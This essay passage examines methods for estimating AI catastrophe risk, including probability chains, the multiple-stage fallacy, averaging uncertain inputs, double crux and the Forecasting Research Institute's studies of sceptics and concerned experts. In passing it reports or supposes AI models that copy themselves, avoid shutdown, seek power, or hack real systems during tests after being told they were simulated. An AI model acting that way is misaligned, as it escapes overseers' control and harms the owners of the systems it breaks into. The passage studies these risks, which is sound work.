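Eli Lifland made a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. He compared the problem to a board game, in which good players think about which positions would let them win, and argued that humanity wins only by reaching a state in which no developer will deploy an AI that disempowers people. Readers of Carlsmith's premises naturally ask whether one system or group of systems would cause a disaster, and may forget how many developers there will be. For this reason, Lifland thought very high probabilities might be right for some premises, even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a winning state matters, but thought asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too much else, including misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

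Carlsmith replied to Soares that a survival chain depends on whether survival needs every item in it. People might manage with less than twenty years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity still had a 20% chance whenever at least one of Soares's three conditions failed, the probability of survival would rise from 22.5% to 38%. The missing-routes objection therefore applies to the pessimist's chain too.

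Which framing seems natural depends on how a person thinks the world works. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* contrasts two groups of people. One group expects many possible responses to AI and notes that humanity has got through earlier dangers without a complete plan. The other, which includes Soares, expects disaster by default because any one of many developers could cause it. The workshop participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but that a pessimistic structure would just replace one bias with another.

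The framing can change what people answer, but it can't change the answer that follows from a consistent set of credences. Carlsmith's three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, divides the future like this:

| By 2070 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build APS systems | 1 − 0.65 | 35.00% |
| People can build them, and alignment is not the harder task | 0.65 × 0.65 | 42.25% |
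| Alignment is the harder task, but there is no catastrophe | 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 | 18.20% |
| Catastrophe by this route | 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 | 4.55% |

The probabilities of the three ways to avoid catastrophe add up to 95.45%, which is 100% minus the 4.55% probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith had tried rephrasing his argument this way, but Soares pointed out that it is a poor check for bias, because the argument still includes three ways to avoid catastrophe, which favors the optimistic conclusion.

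A better check is to write a chain in which survival has to pass every stage. Humanity survives to 2070 only if it survives each of the five decades from the 2020s to the 2060s. If the 4.55% risk were spread evenly, the chance of surviving each decade, given survival so far, would be about 99.1%. Suppose the same person, asked about one decade at a time, puts that chance at 95%. Their risk over five decades is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The 4.55% and 23% estimates can't both be right, so at least one of them came from how the question was asked, though the arithmetic doesn't show which is wrong.

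### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance of extinction or loss of control through misaligned AI at 2.6%. The estimate has five stages, each of which might prevent the catastrophe:

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if earlier stages have not | Futures still heading for catastrophe, of 1,000 |
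|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 900 |
| Ordinary training makes them aligned | 70% | 270 |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 81 |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 32 |
| Superintelligence is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 26 |

Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this was the multiple-stage fallacy in all three of its forms. Bentham's Bulldog had expected the charge. Harms quotes him as saying that he explicitly conditioned on the failure of the other stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thinks his case differs from Silver's because a candidate who wins the first few stages will very likely win the rest, whereas alignment could still succeed after ordinary training had failed, and humanity could still survive if alignment failed.

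Harms answers that intending to condition is not enough. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his uncertainty by taking "the outside view on each step", meaning he judged from general experience rather than from the details of the case. Harms thinks this makes no sense deep inside a chain, where the earlier stages have supplied the details. He gives the absurd example of someone who considers each of the next hundred years separately, thinks a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence sounds about right for each, and ends up with a 63% chance that it kills everyone.

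Harms also applies the method to the stage about near misses. For a shutdown to save humanity, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had himself noted that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three, yet he gave this stage 60%. Harms expects that governments would more likely respond to an AI-made bioweapon by taking over the research and racing each other than by banning the technology.

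Finally, he lists routes that the five stages leave out, such as people misusing an obedient AI, one rogue system among many aligned ones, and a gradual loss of human influence. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated misuse at 8%, more than three times his 2.6% for misalignment. Quoting 2.6% as his estimate of the danger from AI therefore leaves out most of the danger he described.

Cutting the near-miss stage from 60% to 33% raises the total from 2.6% to 4.3%. Bentham's Bulldog gives both alignment stages 70%, but if ordinary training fails, that is some evidence that alignment is hard, which should make other methods less likely to succeed. The two estimates could still be consistent, since the later methods are meant to be better, but only if their advantage offsets this evidence. Someone who thinks it doesn't might put the later stage at 40%, which by itself raises the total to 5.2%.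 Both changes together give 8.7%.

So correcting for the fallacy might triple the estimate, but would still leave it far below the 90% or more that MIRI's leaders give. Most of that gap comes from a disagreement about whether present training methods work, which Harms calls the least tractable part of the dispute. He also accepted a commenter's point that he may have misread Bentham's Bulldog on it. Harms had mainly attacked RLHF, a method that trains AI on human ratings of its answers, while Bentham's Bulldog had probably used the term as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods.

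Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might never build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. With fewer stages to multiply, false modesty about each one distorts the total less. But the second stage combines easy alignment, hard-won alignment and a weak AI into one probability, although each calls for different evidence. A reader can use the two-stage version to check the total and the five-stage version to find where people disagree.

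He also notes that Bentham's Bulldog counts a worldwide ban among the ways to avoid catastrophe. Someone whose estimate is low because they expect a ban agrees with the book that superintelligence is dangerous, and would have to raise the estimate if the ban became less likely. Even with an estimate of 2.6%, Bentham's Bulldog calls the situation dire and encourages readers to work on alignment.

### When the inputs are themselves uncertain

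People are often unsure of the probabilities they multiply. A health economist writing as Froolow argued in *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) that accounting for this uncertainty makes the risk look much smaller. Froolow asked 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises. Without allowing for uncertainty, their answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then simulated 5,000 forecasts, taking each premise's probability from a randomly chosen respondent, and reported a best estimate of 1.6%.

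That 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, an average that very small values pull down sharply. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that the risk in our world is probably low, with a small chance that it is terrifying.

As a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe needs two things to happen, and the probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. There are four equally likely cases, in which the risk is 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median and the ordinary geometric mean are both 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as the result of using 50% for each probability. Most cases fall below the mean because one low probability keeps the product low even when the other is high.

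For most decisions the mean is the right figure to use. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected loss across the four cases is 250,000 lives, but someone who planned around the typical case would expect 90,000. Being less sure of the estimates is no reason to think the risk is lower. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* argues for the mean in reply to Froolow and calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion.

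Suppose instead that catastrophe happens unless two safeguards both work, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance of working. The typical risk is 91% and the mean is 75%. The uncertainty that made the world look safer in the first framing makes it look more dangerous in this one, but it doesn't change the mean in either.

Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has detected aliens. The method works there because they were estimating the probability that the galaxy has no other civilisations. A few possible galaxies crowded with aliens can raise the average number of civilisations without making an empty galaxy any less likely. With AI, the aim is to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and the rare high-risk cases count in full toward that probability.

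Froolow's practical advice still holds despite this objection. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is worth paying to find out which, because the best response differs between the two. The spread of the forecasts is useful for that purpose, but it's no reason to replace 18.7% with 1.6% when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Froolow also acknowledged that the method fails if the answers to different premises are correlated.

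The interactive model of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling software Analytica, lets users see the effect for themselves. They can start from Carlsmith's figures and turn up the uncertainty around each one. The median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves. (It slips very slightly, because the model holds the median of each input fixed rather than its mean.) A formula explains why. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, where E stands for the mean:

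E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

The last term, the covariance, is zero if x and y are independent, so uncertainty then has no effect on the mean. It is positive if they tend to be high together. In the example with two conditions, suppose the same uncertainty affects both probabilities, so that they are either both 10% or both 90%. The risk is then 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41% instead of 25%. Correlation between the inputs can therefore change the expected risk a great deal even when uncertainty alone doesn't. The Analytica model can't show this because its inputs are independent, and it contains only Carlsmith's version of the argument. Its makers suggest comparing it with a model in which survival requires several successes, but they had not built one.

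### Checks to run on a published chain

- Pick the stage nearest the end and imagine that all the earlier ones have happened. Write down the likeliest explanation, then see whether the published figure still looks right in that world.
- Merge neighbouring stages and estimate the merged stage afresh. If the total rises a lot, the original figures were probably too cautious.
- For each stage, ask how likely the outcome would be if that stage failed. If the answer isn't close to zero, add the missing route.
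- If the author adds up routes instead of multiplying stages, look for a single event that would block several of them.
- Write a chain for the opposite outcome, with its own requirements, and fill it in without looking at the first. The two totals should add up to 100%.
- Find out whether the headline figure is a mean, a median or a geometric mean, and use the mean for expected losses.
- Check which outcomes the total covers, and whether it already assumes that people will act to prevent them.

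## Finding the claims that would change a mind

People who compare their probability chains usually find that they disagree about many claims, and some of those disagreements don't affect their conclusions. A *crux* is a claim that would change a person's view of the conclusion if it were settled. Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will speed up economic growth, but learning the answer wouldn't change how dangerous either of them thinks AI is. Growth is not a crux for either of them, so they would do better to discuss a different claim.

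### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a procedure called *double crux* for finding one claim in a disagreement that would change either person's mind if they were wrong about it. *Double Crux*, a published explanation, uses the example of Alice, who wants to put more resources into space exploration, and Bob, who calls that a decadent waste. While they argue about space, each can only restate a position. They learn more by looking for the beliefs behind their positions, because they may be able to check one of those beliefs.

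The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The two people agree to look for the truth together instead of trying to win, and choose one disagreement.
2. They restate it precisely enough that both know what would count as being right.
3. Each separately lists the reasons for their view and marks any that would change their mind if it proved false.
4. They compare lists and look for a claim that one believes, the other denies, and both rely on.
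5. Each imagines learning that they are wrong about that claim, and checks whether their view really would change.
6. They try to settle the claim. If they can't, they treat it as a new disagreement and start again.

Suppose Ana thinks AI will probably cause a disaster and Ben doesn't. They restate the disagreement as whether an AI that its developer can't control will kill at least a million people by 2050. Ana says 30% and Ben says 2%. Ana expects dangerous models to pass safety tests, while Ben expects the tests to catch them. Whether the tests work is a crux only for Ana, so it isn't a double crux. When Ben imagines learning that they don't work, he goes up only to 3%, because he doubts that software could kill a million people at all.

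So they try Ben's doubt instead. If an AI could get a dangerous virus made without anyone noticing, Ben would raise his estimate to 15%. If it couldn't, Ana would lower hers to 8%. They now have a double crux, and they can start to resolve it by finding out what checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. They may still disagree, but by much less.

There is little evidence that double crux works better than an ordinary conversation. CFAR described the core idea as fairly settled but the execution as still "somewhat in flux", and called its explanation a folk recipe. It bases its case for the method on its experience of using and teaching it, not on a controlled comparison. People who choose to attend a reasoning workshop may also be unusually willing to change their minds. For disagreements about AI risk, the best evidence comes from a study that used a similar procedure and measured the results.

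### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of forecasting events over the next year or two. The specialists were much more worried about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion moved neither side much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other properly.

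*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes FRI's second attempt, in April and May 2023. FRI recruited 22 people who already disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

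The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Chance of catastrophe | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
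| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The discussions caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. (GPT-4 had come out in March.) Another lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without wiping people out, which the study's definition excludes. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

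Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because at the end each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group would have. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person can summarise an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing, but these participants had at least heard and remembered what the other side thought.

### Measuring how good a crux is

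The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how they would answer the main question if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures to compare the answers.

*Value of information* is how much a person expects to learn about the conclusion from the answer to a question. The term can also mean how much an answer would improve a decision, but here it concerns beliefs only. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the possible crux. The formula in the study's appendix is:

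VOI = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a person's credences are consistent, this equals the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all the entropy, so a crux can be scored by the percentage that resolving it is expected to remove.

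The study gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. The participant finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

| | Chance | Risk | Entropy (base-10 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.2442 |
| The crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.1009 |
| It does not happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.2642 |
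| Average after the answer | | 25% | 0.2315 |

Entropy falls by 0.0127 on average, which is 5.2% of the oracle's 0.2442. The appendix doesn't mention entropy, but its formula gives the same answer, and the maximum values the study reports for people at 25% and 0.1% equal the entropies of those probabilities. The example is meant to represent the concerned group's typical best crux, which scored 5.29%.

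The crux scores only 5%, but its answer would change this person's estimate by 7.5 percentage points on average, a fifth of the 37.5 points an oracle would change it by. The score is lower than a fifth because the entropy measure gives less credit to moderate shifts and more to answers that bring someone close to certainty. For the sceptics, the typical best crux scored 9.53%, but they had far less uncertainty to remove.

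*Value of discrimination* is how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. The study measures disagreement with the same divergence, taken in both directions and added together. For credences a and b in a yes-or-no question, that simplifies to:

disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after they learn the answer. The two people may disagree about how likely each answer is, so the study combines their estimates using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value means they should end up closer together, and a negative value means further apart.

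In the appendix's example, two people agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring a 60% chance of doom. One is 99% sure AGI will arrive and the other is 99% sure it won't, so their estimates of doom are 60% and 1%. Their disagreement is 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. Their combined odds make those outcomes equally likely, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77 and the value of discrimination is about 0.5. Whether AGI will arrive is therefore an excellent double crux, even though one answer would increase their disagreement.

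### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project testing for dangerous abilities will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%.

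The table shows the pair with the middle score on this question. (The names are aliases.)

| | Blake, sceptical | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| They do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to 22%. On the study's measure, learning whether the event happens should close 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as 1.2 of the 22.7 points between them, although averaging the two gaps directly gives about 1.0.

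The gap between Blake and Yael grows if the evaluators find the abilities. They expect to converge mainly because the evaluators are more likely to find nothing, which would reassure Yael. Blake's estimate hardly changes, so a good crux doesn't have to bring two sides to a figure in the middle, though people often picture it that way.

Other pairs had much better cruxes. The same question should close 23% of the disagreement between Riley, who was at 30%, and a sceptic called Flint, who was at 1.1%. For another pair, a question about whether an AI will write and deploy better AI software without permission should close 22% of the disagreement. Two people trying double crux may therefore do better than the group medians suggest if they look for their own crux instead of using one from a published list.

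### What would move each side

Apart from that question, the two groups had different cruxes. The sceptics would learn most from questions about lethal technologies, about whether an AI interferes in an election on its own initiative, and about whether developers shut an AI down because it had sought power. The concerned group would learn most from questions about progress on alignment and war between major powers. If most experts accepted that alignment had been solved, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%, and the median sceptic's would not change.

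Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five named alignment researchers. If at least three of those researchers halved their estimates of the risk, Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15%. Otherwise it would rise to about 34%. A sceptic called Claire would ignore the researchers either way, so this question should widen the gap between Claire's and Riley's estimates by about 10%. Someone who trusts a group's judgement can reasonably expect it to change its mind only for a good reason, so the participants probably didn't mean that they would simply copy their peers.

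For the median member of either group, the answers to six questions wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. The six included two heavily debated questions, whether American economic growth would average 4% or more and whether the United States would require tests before companies deploy AI. A testing requirement could still reduce the risk, but news of one wouldn't change participants' overall estimate, partly because governments might impose it in response to frightening developments.

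The study's rankings are shaky. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants to see how much the rankings depended on who took part, and found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. Answers also changed with the time available. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. With ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant said these disasters would raise the risk to 37%. With an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate.

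### Four disagreements about the long run

Since the 2030 questions explained so little, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for disagreements about later events. They found four main ones:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living person will remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
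- how well society will respond to the danger

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. They disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks could take a long time, and that robots and widespread adoption would lag behind.

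The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes that included the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing as well as extinction. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it after. The gap between the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% therefore depends heavily on the deadline and on counting only outcomes that almost nobody survives.

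The two groups also disagreed about how to reason. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see real examples of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to something as new as AI. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that this may not be a general difference in outlook, because anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it is a bad sign for the AI risk argument that it failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. The study can't settle the disagreement, since nobody has shown that either group can forecast events decades away.

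*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the version of the study published in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*. It explores the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original report's subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

### Asking experts for better questions

There may be better cruxes that the participants didn't find. In *Conditional Trees*, another FRI study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to look for them. They interviewed 24 people: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. Linked together, the events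 form a simple version of the Bayesian networks described earlier.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precise questions about future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

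The best near-term question was whether AI systems will take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It scored 3.55% of what an oracle would score. The best platform question of any date was whether a project to align superintelligent AI would succeed, and it scored 0.28%.

People on forecasting platforms often choose questions because the events matter in themselves, not to find cruxes. The study shows that looking for informative questions works better than taking popular ones, which is useful but not surprising. It doesn't show that the interviews work better than a simpler search, such as emailing a few experts. The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter ones or help from language models.

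With only eight forecasters, a few unusual answers could change the ratio a lot. All the superforecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk and all the experts were very concerned, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of prior opinion. The forecasters also made quick guesses about how they would react to unlikely events, and nobody yet knows whether those guesses are accurate.

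### Where the 2023 cruxes stand in late 2026

Nearly all the questions in the adversarial collaboration ask whether something will happen by 2030. Before the deadline, these questions can only be answered yes, so it would be a mistake to judge from the early answers which side is winning.

One question asked whether an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The answer is probably now yes, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both of the last two lists, was made with AI in November 2026. The formal answer depends on how the proof was found, since the criteria require a panel of experts to agree that prompts to an AI system identified the key pieces of the solution.

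The median concerned participant had given this mathematical achievement a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. It was still a poor crux, because by both groups' own estimates it would barely change their disagreement about the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group's median estimate of that risk was 20% if the achievement happened and 23.75% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

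The criteria for the best shared crux are much harder to meet. An evaluator has to conclude that leading models can acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid being switched off, either in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help. That skill might help an AI acquire resources, but it doesn't establish that a model can copy itself or avoid being switched off. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had already complained that, for models that need specialised hardware, part of the wording was far more demanding than the rest.

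Another question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI that cost them at least $10 million, after it shows power-seeking behaviour. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking on its own initiative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models breaking into real systems during tests, although they had been told they were in a simulation. Whether that counts as acting on their own initiative is debatable. Developers must also try to disable or destroy the model because of what it did. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, Reuters reported. That decision doesn't qualify, because a company can keep a model running without releasing it.

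The forecasting question is whether an AI will be more accurate in 2030 than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on the same 100 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best people narrowly ahead of the best AI systems and expected parity in about six months. FRI has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compares constantly improving models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. To settle the question, people and AIs would have to answer the same set in 2030. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 33% chance of winning and the median sceptic gave it 19%. Both figures now look low.

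There is better evidence about the 2022 tournament, because many of its questions were due to be settled by dates that have now passed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts of the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models did significantly better than participants expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

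This counts against the sceptics' view that AI will take centuries to overtake people. It bears much less on whether AI will want to kill anyone or could kill everyone, so a sceptic who relied mainly on those two points could accept all of it and still put the risk well below 1%.

### If people find cruxes and still don't move

The main objection to all these methods is that people don't change their minds even after they find cruxes. The tournament lasted four months and the collaboration eight weeks, and both ended with the two sides about as far apart as they began. Results in other fields are similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when each theory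 held, without abandoning their own.

People can change their minds in response to facts, though. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that a conversation with an AI that answered a person's specific reasons durably and substantially weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory. General arguments about AI risk seem to do less. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a survey of about 570 people in which reading such arguments without replies raised their estimates of the risk by an average of 1.3%. The conspiracy experiments had an advantage because the relevant facts were already available, whereas debates about AI risk depend on facts that nobody can look up yet, such as whether an AI will resist being switched off in 2029.

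Finding a crux also shouldn't change anyone's estimate by itself, because the two people have learned which question matters but not its answer. If someone's credences are consistent, their current estimate is already the average of what they would think after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1% or above. Confident people should expect to move little, whether or not their confidence is justified.

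One sceptic noticed that their own forecast broke this rule. They had put the risk at 0.000001%, then guessed that there was about a 50% chance they would change that figure within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise an estimate, and sees little chance of lowering it, should raise it now. The sceptic multiplied the estimate by ten, and later by ten again, admitting that there was very little logic behind the second change. The estimate was still tiny, but looking for what would change it had exposed a mistake.

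A more serious version of the objection is that people may not respond as they predicted once they learn the answer. In the 2023 study, concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers had started paying attention. They were wrong about what would change their estimates, although they were still willing to change them.

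The proper test is to record what people say they would believe after each possible answer, wait for the actual answer, and then ask them what they believe now. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this when their questions resolve in 2030. FRI could start sooner with the question about famous mathematical problems, since it already has participants' 2023 predictions of what they would think if an AI solved one.

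## Turning partly accepted claims into an order of priorities

Someone who is 90% sure that AI will advance quickly still can't choose between actions until they know how much good each one would do if it does and if it doesn't. One way to combine the two has four steps:

1. List the options that compete for the same money or time.
2. Write beside each option the claims it needs to be worth much.
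3. Estimate its value when those claims hold and when they fail.
4. Multiply each value by the credence in that case, and add up the results.

The total is the option's *expected value*, and sorting the options by it gives an order of priority.

We can rule out some options before assigning any probabilities. If a conference would never do more good than a training course and would sometimes do less, the course *dominates* it, and there is no reason to choose the conference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports near-consensus among researchers on dropping dominated options. It finds no such agreement on how to choose among the rest, though expected value is the most widely discussed method.

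### Four readers and three options

This invented example uses two claims:

- **S (soon):** AI does nearly all cognitive work within ten years.
- **H (hard):** when AI does get that far, the alignment methods in use fail.

A donor can pay for alignment research, for defence against misuse (such as screening DNA orders), or for slow institution-building (such as training inspectors and negotiating treaties). The table shows how much good one unit of money does.

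| | S and H | S only | H only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Misuse defence | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Institution-building | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Research is useful only if H is true, and it is most useful when little time is left. Defence is most useful when powerful AI arrives soon and obeys whoever is using it. Institutions need time, so they are of little use if S is true and powerful AI arrives soon.

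One reader gives S a credence of 0.9, and gives H 0.8 if S is true and 0.5 if it isn't. The four cases, in the order of the table, then have probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05. The expected value of research is:

0.72 × 10 + 0.18 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 1 = 7.73

The same sum for each option and for three more readers gives:

| Reader | S | H | Research | Defence | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
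| Soon, hard | 0.9 | 0.8 if S, 0.5 if not | **7.7** | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Soon, easy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | **7.1** | 2.2 |
| Late, hard | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 | **6.6** |
| Late, easy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | **4.2** |

The two readers who expect alignment to be hard have different top priorities. The two who expect AI to come late share a top priority, although they disagree completely about alignment. Sorting people into worried and unworried would therefore be a poor way to predict their spending.

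### Where the order changes

If S is certain and h is the credence in H, research is worth 10h + 1(1 − h), or 1 + 9h, and defence is worth 4h + 8(1 − h), or 8 − 4h. Research is worth more when h is above 7/13, or about 0.54. A donor whose credence in H is 60% and one whose credence is 95% should therefore both put research first, and they don't need to settle which of them is right.

The switching point can be far from 50%. For someone who gives H a probability of 0.8 whether or not S is true, research becomes a higher priority than institutions once the probability of S passes about 0.24. That person could think S is probably false and still be right to fund research first, because research does fairly well if AI comes late, while institutions do very badly if it comes soon.

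*High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, a post by a member of the MTAIR project, recommends finding these thresholds before doing detailed forecasting. If every plausible estimate of the probability of catastrophe lies between 10% and 90%, and the same policy is best throughout that range, more analysis is a waste of money.

Thresholds in real policy can concern claims that few people think to forecast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than a year, so that rivals don't overtake. The final AI system in the model starts out about 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows. Safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times, which takes at least 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety. Development would take 18 months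 at full speed, so with the permitted delay it can last 30. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the model assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity. The model's inputs are forecasters' judgements, so 0.57 is no guide to actual policy, but the result gives supporters of slowing down a reason to want to know how productive safety research is.

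### Decision cruxes

A *decision crux* is a claim that would change which action is best if it were settled. Its importance depends on the *value of information*, here meaning how much knowing whether the claim is true would improve the decision's expected outcome.

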